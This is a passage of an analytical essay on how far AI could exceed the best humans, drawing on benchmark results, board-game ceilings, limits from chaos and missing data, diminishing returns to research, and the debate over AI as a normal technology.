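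Scores rose faster on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), reports a best score of about 5% at the launch in July 2025 and 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra later solved the one problem that no AI had solved. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026 after finding errors in many FrontierMath problems. However, the corrections can't plausibly explain such a large rise. The test is also a poor measure of how wide the human range is, because its problems come from many branches of mathematics and few mathematicians could attempt most of them.

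ARC-AGI-3 is at the other extreme, a set of game-like environments that people can solve without specialist knowledge. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that humans can solve all of the environments. Its results for AI in 2026 were:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
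| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, setup with features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

The foundation's first paper gave the best score in March as 0.37%, for a different model, and an April revision raised that figure to 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Software that helped the model manage its notes and earlier moves raised the score to 99.9% on the same day, so that increase was not a gain over time.

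Even without it, the score rose by 62 percentage points in under six months. That is much faster than chess, but the starting points differ. The chess figure begins with machines at a human beginner's level, whereas models began ARC-AGI-3 far below ordinary people. The 100% for humans also describes people as a group, so it doesn't show when a machine passed the weakest person or the median. Organisations tend to choose new tests that current models fail, and they can't tell beforehand whether models will succeed in six months or ten years. People then hear most about the tests on which scores rose fastest.

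### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025 a user on X called the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the gap, partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that the gap was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years, and that machines had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with GPT-4o or o1.

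He also said he had won the one clear bet his peers had offered on the question. He was probably referring to a 2022 forecast about whether an AI would win gold at the IMO by the end of 2025. He had put the chance at over 16%, while Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress, had put it at 8%.

Readers then disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. Some had always taken the drawing to be about the enormous space to the right of Einstein, and couldn't see how recent progress counted against it. Yudkowsky explained that he had been wrong about how long machines would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, and that he hadn't meant to comment on the space beyond Einstein.

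His concession therefore affects only one meaning of premise 3. Even if machines need years to cross the human range, humans can still be close together in brain design, with plenty of headroom above them. But the concession matters a lot for anyone who relied on a fast crossing. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had said that AI capability was likely to rise rapidly at some point, over weeks or hours instead of years or decades. His defenders can reply that this forecast was about an AI able to improve itself, and that such an AI may not exist yet.

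People in the discussion proposed several reasons why the crossing was slower than the drawing had led them to expect.

One explanation is that knowledge can stand in for intelligence. A language model has read far more than any person, so it can often recall a method that a person would have to invent. On this view, current models are less intelligent than they look, and adding more knowledge moves them slowly through the human range. A more intelligent design might cross it much faster. Models need far more text than a child does, which supports this view. So do the first ARC-AGI-3 results, in which models scored close to zero on unfamiliar games months after AI systems had won gold at the IMO. The rise in scores to 62.7% makes the explanation less convincing, although companies may have trained their models on similar games. Critics also doubt that anyone can separate intelligence from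 knowledge of how to solve problems.

Another explanation is that models learned from human text. Imitating millions of ordinary writers quickly brings a model to a roughly ordinary level, but there is much less text by people as able as Einstein, and none by anyone far above him. Progress should therefore slow once models have learned what they can from imitation. The record shows no obvious slowdown. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that models can complete half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

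*AI Futures Model* (2025), by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, offers a possible reason for the faster growth. In 2024 companies began to use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, so it no longer depends only on human examples. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, expects growth to slow towards its earlier rate as companies become unable to expand this training so quickly. Imitation could therefore explain why models reached the human range when they did, though it doesn't explain what has happened since.

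Others think the drawing fails because AI abilities are uneven. A model can have more knowledge than Einstein did and still be worse than an inexperienced office worker at managing a project for a month. If so, machines did not reach the village idiot's level on any single date, and the time they take to cross the human range depends on the ability. This view fits the evidence best, since crossings range from three years for labelling photographs to 49 for chess. The question behind the drawing, how quickly a machine without such weaknesses would pass the best humans, remains open because nobody has built one.

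### The human range as a unit

Some forecasters define superintelligence using the gap between an ordinary professional and the best one. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) is part of the research for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. It defines artificial superintelligence as a system that surpasses the best human professional at "every cognitive task" by twice as much as that professional surpasses the median one. In the December 2025 version, AI Futures Project changed "every cognitive task" to "virtually all", which is closer to Bostrom's definition.

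They define a superintelligent AI researcher using ratios between the value of different people's research work at a leading AI company. If the top researcher's work is worth m times the median researcher's, a superintelligent researcher's work must be worth m² times the top researcher's. It must also finish tasks 30 times as fast as the top researcher, and the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers.

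For an estimate of m, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median of the eight answers was 6.25. If we use that as a rough value for m:

median researcher = 1
top researcher = 6.25
superintelligent researcher = 6.25 × 6.25² ≈ 244

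The superintelligent researcher would be worth about 39 times the top human. The full definition also describes the system as "2 doublings more" above the top researcher than the top one is above the median. Taken literally, that would make it worth 4 × 6.25, or 25, times the top human. The two versions agree only when the top researcher is worth 4 times the median one, as Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated before they saw the answers.

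The general definition is demanding when applied to chess. AI Impacts quotes 2200 as a professional rating, and the highest human rating was 2882, a gap of 682 points. Elo differences already represent ratios of expected scores, so a superintelligent player would need to exceed the human record by twice that gap, or 1,364 points, for a rating of 4246. AI Impacts put the best program in 2020 at 3558, on a separate computer list that isn't strictly comparable. Even if the median professional were rated 2500, the target would be 3646. By this standard, the best chess program of 2020 was probably not superintelligent, although no human had a realistic chance of beating it in a match.

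The unit also gives strange results on tasks that people do about equally well. At noughts and crosses, the gap between the median good player and the best is zero, so any perfect player counts as superintelligent.

To turn the unit into a forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the value of researchers' work follows a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve and equal ratios of value correspond to equal numbers of standard deviations. They also assume that each doubling of the total effort put into AI software multiplies the value of an AI researcher by a fixed factor.

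In one example, an AI equal to the median researcher arrives after 10 years' worth of human research, and one equal to the top researcher after 15. Total effort has grown by a factor of 1.5. A superintelligent researcher is twice as far again on a ratio scale, so effort has to grow by 1.5 twice more:

15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75

That means about 19 more years if humans did all the work. If the first step had taken 10 years instead of 5, the estimate would be 60 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast for humans working alone is also 19 years, with an 80% range from 2.3 to 380 years. They expect AI researchers to do the work, which shortens the median to about four months. They say the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

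The calculation assumes that, after allowing for the growth in effort, moving a given distance above the best human is no harder than moving the same distance within the human range. The mutation argument gives a reason to doubt this. If top researchers are ahead of median ones partly because they have fewer faults, the size of their lead doesn't show how hard it is to improve on a brain without faults. The lead may also come from experience or from access to the best projects. Eight friends' impressions of their colleagues can't show how much each of these causes contributes.

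For the December 2025 version of its model, AI Futures Project estimated how fast AI would improve at choosing and interpreting experiments, using historical data on how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various measures. With the new estimate, improvements in that skill alone no longer make progress faster and faster in the median case. Each doubling of AI research speed would take about 20% longer than the one before, whereas in the earlier model each took about 30% less time.

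## How much room there is above the best humans

Measuring superintelligence in multiples of the human range only works for tasks where the best possible performance is far enough above the best human performance. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no AI could play it better. There is enormous room above the best humans in mental arithmetic, since a cheap laptop can multiply numbers with thousands of digits in a fraction of a second.

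For most tasks, nobody knows the best possible performance, so nobody can calculate how far the best humans are from it. Board games are easier to study because their rules are fixed and programs now play them far better than people do.

### Draughts, chess and Go

Draughts (checkers) has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also searched forwards from the start until the lines of play that mattered reached those known positions. They could skip a line once they had shown that one player had a better option, so the forward search covered only about 10¹⁴ positions, or about one in every five million.

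The proof gives a standard for judging human play. Grandmasters had believed for decades that the game was a draw. The researchers compared the main lines of the proof with human analysis and found that the humans had made only unimportant errors.

The best player was Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor who lost three games between 1950 and 1991, by Schaeffer and colleagues' count. Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992) counts seven losses since 1948, including two to the program Chinook in the 1992 world championship match. The longer period probably explains the difference. *Marion Tinsley* (Schaeffer, 1996) reports that after a loss in 1950, Tinsley won every tournament he entered outright except his last, where he tied for first.

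Tinsley's record may slightly overstate how well he played, because it shows only the mistakes that his opponents could punish. Chinook beat him twice in a single match, almost as many losses as he had suffered in the previous four decades. But he was 65 by then, and he still won the match. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player. Even a perfect player, though, could rarely have done better than draw with Tinsley at his best, so there was very little room to improve on his results.

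There is much more room in chess. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882, while the program Stockfish was rated about 3650 on one of the main computer rating lists in 2025. By the usual rating formula, a program with that lead would be expected to score about 99 points in 100 games. The gap to the world champion is larger, since Gukesh Dommaraju was rated 2783 when he won the title in December 2024. These gaps are approximate because programs earn their ratings against other programs and hardly ever play serious games against top grandmasters.

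Chess games in which the human starts with an advantage offer a rough check on how far programs exceed the best players. In 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, and gave him a different advantage in each, such as an extra pawn. Komodo still won the match by 2½ points to 1½.

The best chess programs may be near a ceiling. They draw nearly all their games against one another from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers make them start from unbalanced positions. Chess is therefore probably a draw with perfect play, as draughts is, although nobody has proved it for chess. The two games differ in how often the best human players make mistakes.

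Go players can measure the gap more directly, because the weaker player can place extra stones on the board before the game begins. Professionals often used to guess that they would need three stones against a perfect player, or four if their lives depended on the result. In January 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie two stones and still beat him. Handicap games since then, most of them informal, suggest that the best professionals need two or three stones for an even contest with the strongest programs.

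The old guess was therefore reasonable, but the programs haven't confirmed it. Their trouble with large rings of stones showed that they are not perfect, so a perfect player might be able to give more stones than the programs can. It might also give fewer, because with enough extra stones on the board, every move loses against perfect replies, and a player that considers only the theoretical result has no reason to prefer one move to another. Winning from there requires knowing which mistakes a human opponent is likely to make.

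A Go program that can give the best human players a handicap of two or three stones wins almost every game against them without a handicap. The room above human play in Go therefore looks much larger when measured in wins than in stones.

### Limits on every mind

In a game, the rules are known, nothing is hidden from the players, and a program can practise millions of times at almost no cost. Outside games, factors other than intelligence may limit what a better mind can achieve.

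Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, thinks no machine, however intelligent, will ever break the laws of physics or compute a function that an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory could not. He is wary of longer lists because people once made the same kind of prediction about beating a top Go professional. We can't infer much from these two limits about how far AI could exceed the best humans in medicine or business, because chaos, missing data and the difficulty of search become obstacles much sooner.

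Search is hard because the number of combinations multiplies with each added choice, which is how the family planning a move ended up with 729 plans to compare. Suppose a charity has to decide which of n projects to fund, and the projects affect one another. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra project doubles the number. A computer that checks a million combinations a second can get through every combination of 36 projects in about 19 hours. A computer a billion times as fast can manage 66 projects in about the same time, only 30 more, because a billion is roughly 2³⁰. With 100 projects, even the faster computer would need about 40 million years.

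Raw speed therefore helps little with this kind of problem, but intelligence can also mean knowing which possibilities to skip. Game programs use alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. If each position offers b moves and the program looks d moves ahead, a full search covers about b^d positions. At best, alpha-beta search covers only about b^(d/2). With 10 moves in each position and 12 moves of lookahead, that best case reduces a trillion positions to a million, so the program can look twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

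Good methods sometimes do far better than that. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no route was shorter, even though the number of possible routes has hundreds of thousands of digits. Most computer scientists suspect that some problems have no shortcut that always works, but nobody has proved it. Someone who needs only a good answer can often find one without checking every possibility.

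No person or program can search chess to the end, but programs still beat the world champion easily because they search further and judge positions better. Exponential growth in the number of options therefore doesn't imply that the best humans are close to the limit.

Chaos is harder to get around. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that two nearly identical states of a simple model of the atmosphere could soon become completely different. His and others' work led to the classical view that nobody can forecast the details of the weather more than about two weeks ahead.

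Better measurement improves weather forecasts less than one might expect, because small errors grow faster than large ones. A mistake about a single cloud can double within hours and then spread to the weather around it. If every error took two days to double, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times as precisely would add ten doublings, or 20 days, to the forecast. But suppose that halving the initial error added one day, halving it again added half a day, and the next halving added a quarter, with the gains continuing to shrink in this way. Forecasters would then never gain more than two days in total, however many times they halved the error.

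Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting the error in today's starting measurements by 90% would extend useful day-to-day weather forecasts by up to five days. Current forecasts are useful for about ten days, so that would bring them roughly to the two-week limit. By this estimate, weather forecasting can still improve somewhat, but a superintelligence that understood the atmosphere perfectly still couldn't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month.

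In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim questioned whether useful weather forecasts are limited to about two weeks. They used GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind had trained on past weather, and adjusted its starting conditions to make its forecasts for 2020 match what had happened. The adjustments reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. They concluded that forecasts well beyond two weeks are possible, given accurate enough starting conditions.

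This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because nobody could have made those forecasts at the time without knowing the later weather, which the researchers used to choose the adjustments. Some of the adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When the researchers gave the same starting conditions to a different model, the error fell by at most 21%, with the largest reduction at four days. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig had found that one machine-learned weather model did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, which the classical limit depends on. A model that lacks this process could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The two-week figure is less secure than it was, but so far nobody has beaten it with forecasts made in advance.

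Missing data can limit a reasoner even when nothing is chaotic. Dominitz and Manski illustrate this with an American election poll from May 2024, in which 54.4% of the people who answered supported Donald Trump. Fewer than 1.4% of those the pollsters approached had answered. The share of support in the whole population is:

respondents' share × response rate + non-respondents' share × (1 − response rate)

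The poll contains no information about the non-respondents' share, which could be anything from 0 to 1. With a response rate of 1.3%, the possible totals run from:

0.544 × 0.013 + 0 × 0.987 ≈ 0.007

to:

0.544 × 0.013 + 1 × 0.987 ≈ 0.994

Based on the poll alone, Trump's support was therefore between 0.7% and 99.4%. Contacting a million more people would not narrow that range if the same proportion answered, and neither would thinking harder about the same replies.

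Pollsters usually assume that, after they adjust for things like age, people who don't answer resemble those who do. That assumption gives an exact figure, but the poll provides no evidence that the assumption is true. Dominitz and Manski prefer a weaker assumption that limits how far the two groups can differ. If they differ by at most five percentage points, for example, Trump's support was between about 49.5% and 59.3%.

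Somebody still has to justify the five points, and a more capable mind could help by finding a better comparison in past elections or designing a follow-up study of people who didn't answer. Dominitz and Manski have doubts about current machine learning, but they allow that AI may one day find a way of deciding under uncertainty that no human can currently imagine. The limit therefore applies to a particular set of data and assumptions, not to everything a capable mind could find out by collecting more data.

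### From limits to small gains

Some critics, including the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, infer from such limits that superintelligence would gain little. Lawrence argues that intelligent decisions depend on predictions, and that every prediction has a horizon beyond which more computing doesn't help.

Sotala, who replied that humans may be nowhere near the limit, adds that how far ahead something can be predicted depends partly on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork and intuition until meteorologists developed good theories, although the atmosphere remained just as chaotic. A field that looks random to people may contain patterns they haven't found.

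Lawrence's argument also depends on how much long-range prediction is needed to succeed. Sotala agrees that no AI could make a plan that covered every possibility. But a chess master can't work out a winning strategy from the first move either, and wins by responding better as the game develops. An AI that could see no further ahead than its rivals might still beat them by noticing changes sooner and adapting faster.

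He also cites evidence that extra ability keeps helping at the top of the human range. A long-running American study has followed more than 5,000 people who did exceptionally well on tests when they were young. Researchers compared the top and bottom quarters of people in the top 1% of ability:

| | General population | Bottom quarter of the top 1% | Top quarter of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned a doctorate | About 1% | 20% | 32% |
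| Held a patent | About 1% | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| Had tenure at a top-50 US university | – | 0.4% | 3% |

In a separate group selected for ability at the one-in-10,000 level, 19% held patents. If more ability stopped helping above some level, the two right-hand columns should be similar.

The tenure figures are weak evidence about headroom, because universities have a limited number of posts and a slightly better candidate can take one from a slightly worse candidate. If everyone became more able, the number of tenured professors would stay the same. Patents are a better measure, but more able people may also go to better universities and choose careers in which patents are common. Even without these problems, the study could only show that returns to ability continue up to the best humans, not how far they continue beyond them.

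Sotala argues that greater intelligence would probably keep bringing benefits beyond the level of the best humans. The biological constraints on the brain, such as its energy use, have nothing to do with how much a smarter mind would gain. It would therefore be a surprising coincidence if the benefits ran out exactly where biology stopped, which would put the ceiling just above Einstein in Yudkowsky's drawing.

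How strange it would be for the ceiling to lie just above the best human depends on where else it could have been. Suppose it lies somewhere between 1 and 100 times the best human's level. If every value in that range is equally likely, the chance that the ceiling is within 10% of the best human is about 0.1%. If the ceiling is equally likely to fall within each doubling of that level, the chance is about 2%. Both chances are small, but the second is about 20 times the first, and the argument gives no basis for choosing between them.

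More importantly, the calculation treats the ceiling and the human level as unrelated. In some cases they clearly are related, because natural selection or people have been pushing the human level towards the ceiling for a long time. Natural selection brought the eye's rod cells to the physical limit of sensitivity, and generations of draughts players studied the same openings until the best of them rarely made a losing move. People also tend to choose games and set examinations that the best of them can nearly master.

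Sotala mentions a rival explanation that would weaken the argument further. Returns to intelligence may have been diminishing all along, but for most of human history a slightly better brain was still worth the extra food it needed. Evolution would then have stopped roughly where this was no longer true, leaving people on the flatter part of the curve.

But evolution favored intelligence only when it led to more surviving children, which is a poor guide to the value of intelligence in physics or engineering. Evolution was also limited by the food an animal could find. A company that can buy more electricity will find it worthwhile to keep increasing intelligence well past the point where evolution stopped. The rival explanation therefore makes modest returns more plausible for tasks like the ones our ancestors faced, such as judging other people's moods, than for tasks that nobody attempted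 until a few centuries ago.

The coincidence argument also refers to a single ceiling, but each task has its own. The best human players turned out to be close to the ceiling in draughts but not in chess. It would be a remarkable coincidence if people were near the limit at every task, and almost as surprising if they were near it at none.

### Thorstad on diminishing returns

Even where there is plenty of room above the best humans, further gains may become steadily harder. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses this point against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that it will then improve as fast as writers such as Bostrom expect. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting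 level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad says a claim like this needs very strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect slower growth.

Good ideas tend to become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling only because companies spent so much more on research. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same decline, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

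The slowest step also limits growth. If engineers made nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous but couldn't speed up the rest, the program would run only ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. Transistors are already so small that physical laws make further shrinking difficult.

Thorstad's most direct evidence is that performance has grown more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power people used had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. Thorstad adds that the best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million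 times more intelligent.

The straight lines depend partly on the units. Elo differences represent ratios of expected scores, so when a rating rises steadily, the ratio rises exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure that grows exponentially, and METR's task lengths, which keep doubling, are one. Twice the task length needn't mean twice the intelligence, so this doesn't refute him, but it does show that how fast growth looks depends on what researchers measure.

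In the semiconductor example, chips improved rapidly for four decades even though each researcher achieved less. If AI systems do the research, companies can run more copies, which might make up for falling productivity for some time. Thorstad would reply that the copies need chips and electricity, so the bottleneck moves to the factories.

Thorstad argues strongly against a rise to infinity in 18 months. He also shows how little evidence there is for Chalmers's thesis that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence. Chalmers's main example is that Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person could not. Thorstad points out that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before anybody had used up the easy ideas. Turing may also have been much better than his contemporaries at designing machines without being more intelligent than all of them.

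None of this sets a limit on how far AI could eventually go. If each improvement took twice as long as the one before, progress would be slow, but AI could still end up far above the best humans.

### Why so little has changed

By 2026, the debate about returns to intelligence had shifted from future AI to existing AI. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith argued that AI was already smarter than people in important ways. He reported that a model had just disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years, and that Terence Tao, whom he called the greatest living mathematician, had used AI to help understand the solution. Yet Smith saw little sign that AI had transformed the world. People still drove to work and collected their pay, productivity growth was decent but not amazing, and slightly more people drove long-distance lorries than a decade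 earlier.

Smith quotes several explanations. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks, including governance and other kinds of friction. François Chollet suggests that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. He thinks of it as how efficiently a mind turns information into useful results, and efficiency has a maximum. He compares increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, since further polishing makes little difference once the ball is nearly round. Chollet accepts that smart people have not quite reached the maximum and that machines will also have faster processing and better memory, but he thinks people can get most of those benefits from tools.

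Clifford Sosin, another writer whom Smith quotes, argues that the limit is outside the mind, in how few facts people have about the world. Reasoning fills the gaps between those facts. In mathematics, coding and most administrative work, the gaps are orderly and answers are easy to check, so a better reasoner makes rapid progress. But most of what matters, he says, involves complex systems, where progress requires finding new facts. This resembles Dominitz and Manski's point about missing data.

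Smith had made a similar suggestion a year earlier. He wrote that talking to Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao sounds like a fairly smart normal person when the subject is where to have lunch. AI might surpass Tao at mathematics without ever becoming much better than a thoughtful human at recommending restaurants. This seems plausible, because a friend who knows your tastes has most of the useful information, and whether you enjoy the meal also depends on how well the cook does that evening. But lunch is an easy case for this view, and we can't infer from it whether doctors or engineers are equally close to the limit.

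If the economy has barely changed, returns to intelligence may be weak, so that better thinking would improve results only slightly even if everybody acted on it. Alternatively, returns may be strong but adoption slow, because companies haven't reorganised their work and regulators haven't approved new methods. Electric motors, for example, were available in the 1880s, but American manufacturers saw the largest gains in the 1920s, after they had redesigned their buildings around them. Productivity figures from 1900 would have badly understated the motor's value.

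Physical bottlenecks can produce the same figures even when adoption is complete. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test on patients. An AI that designs drugs instantly would cut the total from ten years to eight, however good its designs were and however quickly companies adopted it. But a more capable system could also help by choosing better drugs to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If the system raised the number that succeed to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. That would require existing data to contain enough clues about which drugs will fail, and nobody knows yet whether they do.

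Organisations that already use the best models for everything they can would provide more useful evidence than national statistics, which can't separate these explanations. If these organisations kept improving only slightly as the models got better, returns would probably be weak in their line of work. If they pulled far ahead of similar organisations, slow adoption would be the better explanation for the rest of the economy. Mathematics comes closest to such a test today, because a proof doesn't need a factory or a regulator's approval. Better models have quickly produced better results in mathematics, which counts against weak returns there. But Sosin would expect that, since mathematics is one of his orderly subjects.

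Smith expects that AI could bring huge productivity gains even if no machine becomes much more intelligent than the best people. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, which is falling, while companies can add machine minds by building data centres. He compares this to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city. If he is right, the economy could grow enormously in the coming decades, but we would learn little from that growth about how far AI can exceed any individual human's intelligence, because the growth would come from having more minds at work.

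## Whether people with tools are already near the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share Chollet's view that people can get much of what machines offer by using tools. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but argue that AI won't leave people far behind because people will have tools too, including AI.

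### Power, tools and speed

Narayanan and Kapoor reject drawings like Yudkowsky's, partly because they don't think one scale can rank different species by intelligence. Their main objection is that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. They think the effects of AI depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power comes mostly from knowledge and tools. People today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Compared with people who had no technology, modern humans are already "superintelligent" in a sense. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that biology doesn't limit human ability.

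They admit that chess seems to contradict this, since a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than copy its moves. They attribute the program's superiority to its speed, and think that few tasks outside games require long calculations at high speed or very fast reactions. In the exceptions, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people control the rest.

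In many other tasks, they expect a high irreducible error, which is the error any predictor would still make with the available data. They think people are already close to that limit in forecasting and persuasion, and they make a prediction about each.

Comparing modern people with their ancestors shows how much tools matter when the brain stays the same. It can't show how much a better brain would matter, so it is weak support for claims about biology.

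The explanation of chess is also incomplete. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a program to choose moves without looking ahead. It scored each legal move once, played the one with the highest score, and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that speed still mattered, because the program learned from millions of positions scored by Stockfish, a fast-searching program. If so, speed during training can produce good judgement later, and the same might happen outside games wherever a program can practise or learn from good examples.

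### Culture and the comparison with apes

Comparisons with apes provide what the comparison with our ancestors lacks, a difference in brains. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans in 2007. Some tests were about the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. The others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or working out what someone was pointing at. The average scores were:

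| | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young humans stand out mainly for their skills in learning from others. The test may exaggerate the difference, because the demonstrators were human, so only the children were learning from their own species. Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tests, yet human adults are far better than chimpanzees at dealing with the physical world. Much of that advantage must develop after the age of two and a half, and a lot of it comes from other people.

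The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the case for accumulated knowledge in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate a fern called nardoo, and the explorers learned to gather it and grind it into flour, but they didn't copy the whole method of preparation. Henrich thinks the nardoo they ate still contained a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills died, while their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha. The explorers were intelligent and had a strong reason to find the right method, but they failed to work out what generations of local people had learned.

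This evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human power comes largely from shared knowledge. It also means that comparing a machine with one unaided person understates what people can do.

Biology still matters, because how much a mind can gain from culture depends on how well it can learn. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, surrounded by human tools and teaching, never acquired more than a small part of human culture. A better learner might gain far more from the same books than any human does. AI models also inherit human culture by learning from human writing, so accumulated knowledge gives people no lasting advantage over them, except for knowledge that nobody has written down.

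### Tools that people can check

Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. In one way this is almost true by definition, because a person can always match an AI by copying its answers. But by that standard, a seven-year-old using Stockfish on a phone would count as a better chess player than the world champion playing alone.

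A more useful standard is whether the person can still direct the tool and check its results. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet decides what to calculate, can test a few cells by hand and would notice an absurd total. The spreadsheet helps with limited working memory, but the accountant still makes the judgements. A chess player who asks a program for a move usually can't tell why that move is better than the program's second choice, so overruling the program is more likely to lead to a worse move than a better one.

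People can lose this ability to contribute as a tool improves. In 2005, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament in which grandmasters could also use computers. They won largely because they knew when to trust each program and which positions to examine more deeply. Programs have since become so strong that this skill adds little. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, nearly every game at the highest level is now a draw.

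Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they care about control, not about who deserves credit for a move. The child with the phone still decides whether to play chess. They expect human work to consist increasingly of specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing them. This is a serious answer about power, but in giving it they would concede that the machine may be much better at the task itself.

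### Forecasting

Their first prediction is that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at predicting geopolitical events such as elections, above all when those people work in teams and use simple automated tools.

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. (Brier's original version gives double these numbers.)

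Suppose that p is the true chance of an event given all the available information, and f is the forecast. Then:

expected Brier score = p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part is the irreducible error, and the second is the part that a better forecaster could remove. If the true chance is 70%, even a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21. Someone who says 60% expects 0.22, and someone who says 50% expects 0.25. The gap of 0.01 between the first two is therefore a quarter of the improvement that anyone could make on saying 50%. Nobody can observe p for a single election, so we can't tell from a forecaster's score alone how close they are to the limit.

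The best evidence on trained people comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions. In a 2014 paper they reported that a short course in probability and working in a team each improved accuracy. Elite teams made up of the top 2% of the first year's forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, did better still.

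Researchers reported in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen about as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The ordinary forecasters were therefore well short of the limit, but the comparison can't show whether the superforecasters had reached it.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared AI with professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, since 2024. It combines the forecasts of ten Pros into one team and those of the ten best AI programs, or bots, into another. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores against the Pros:

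| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
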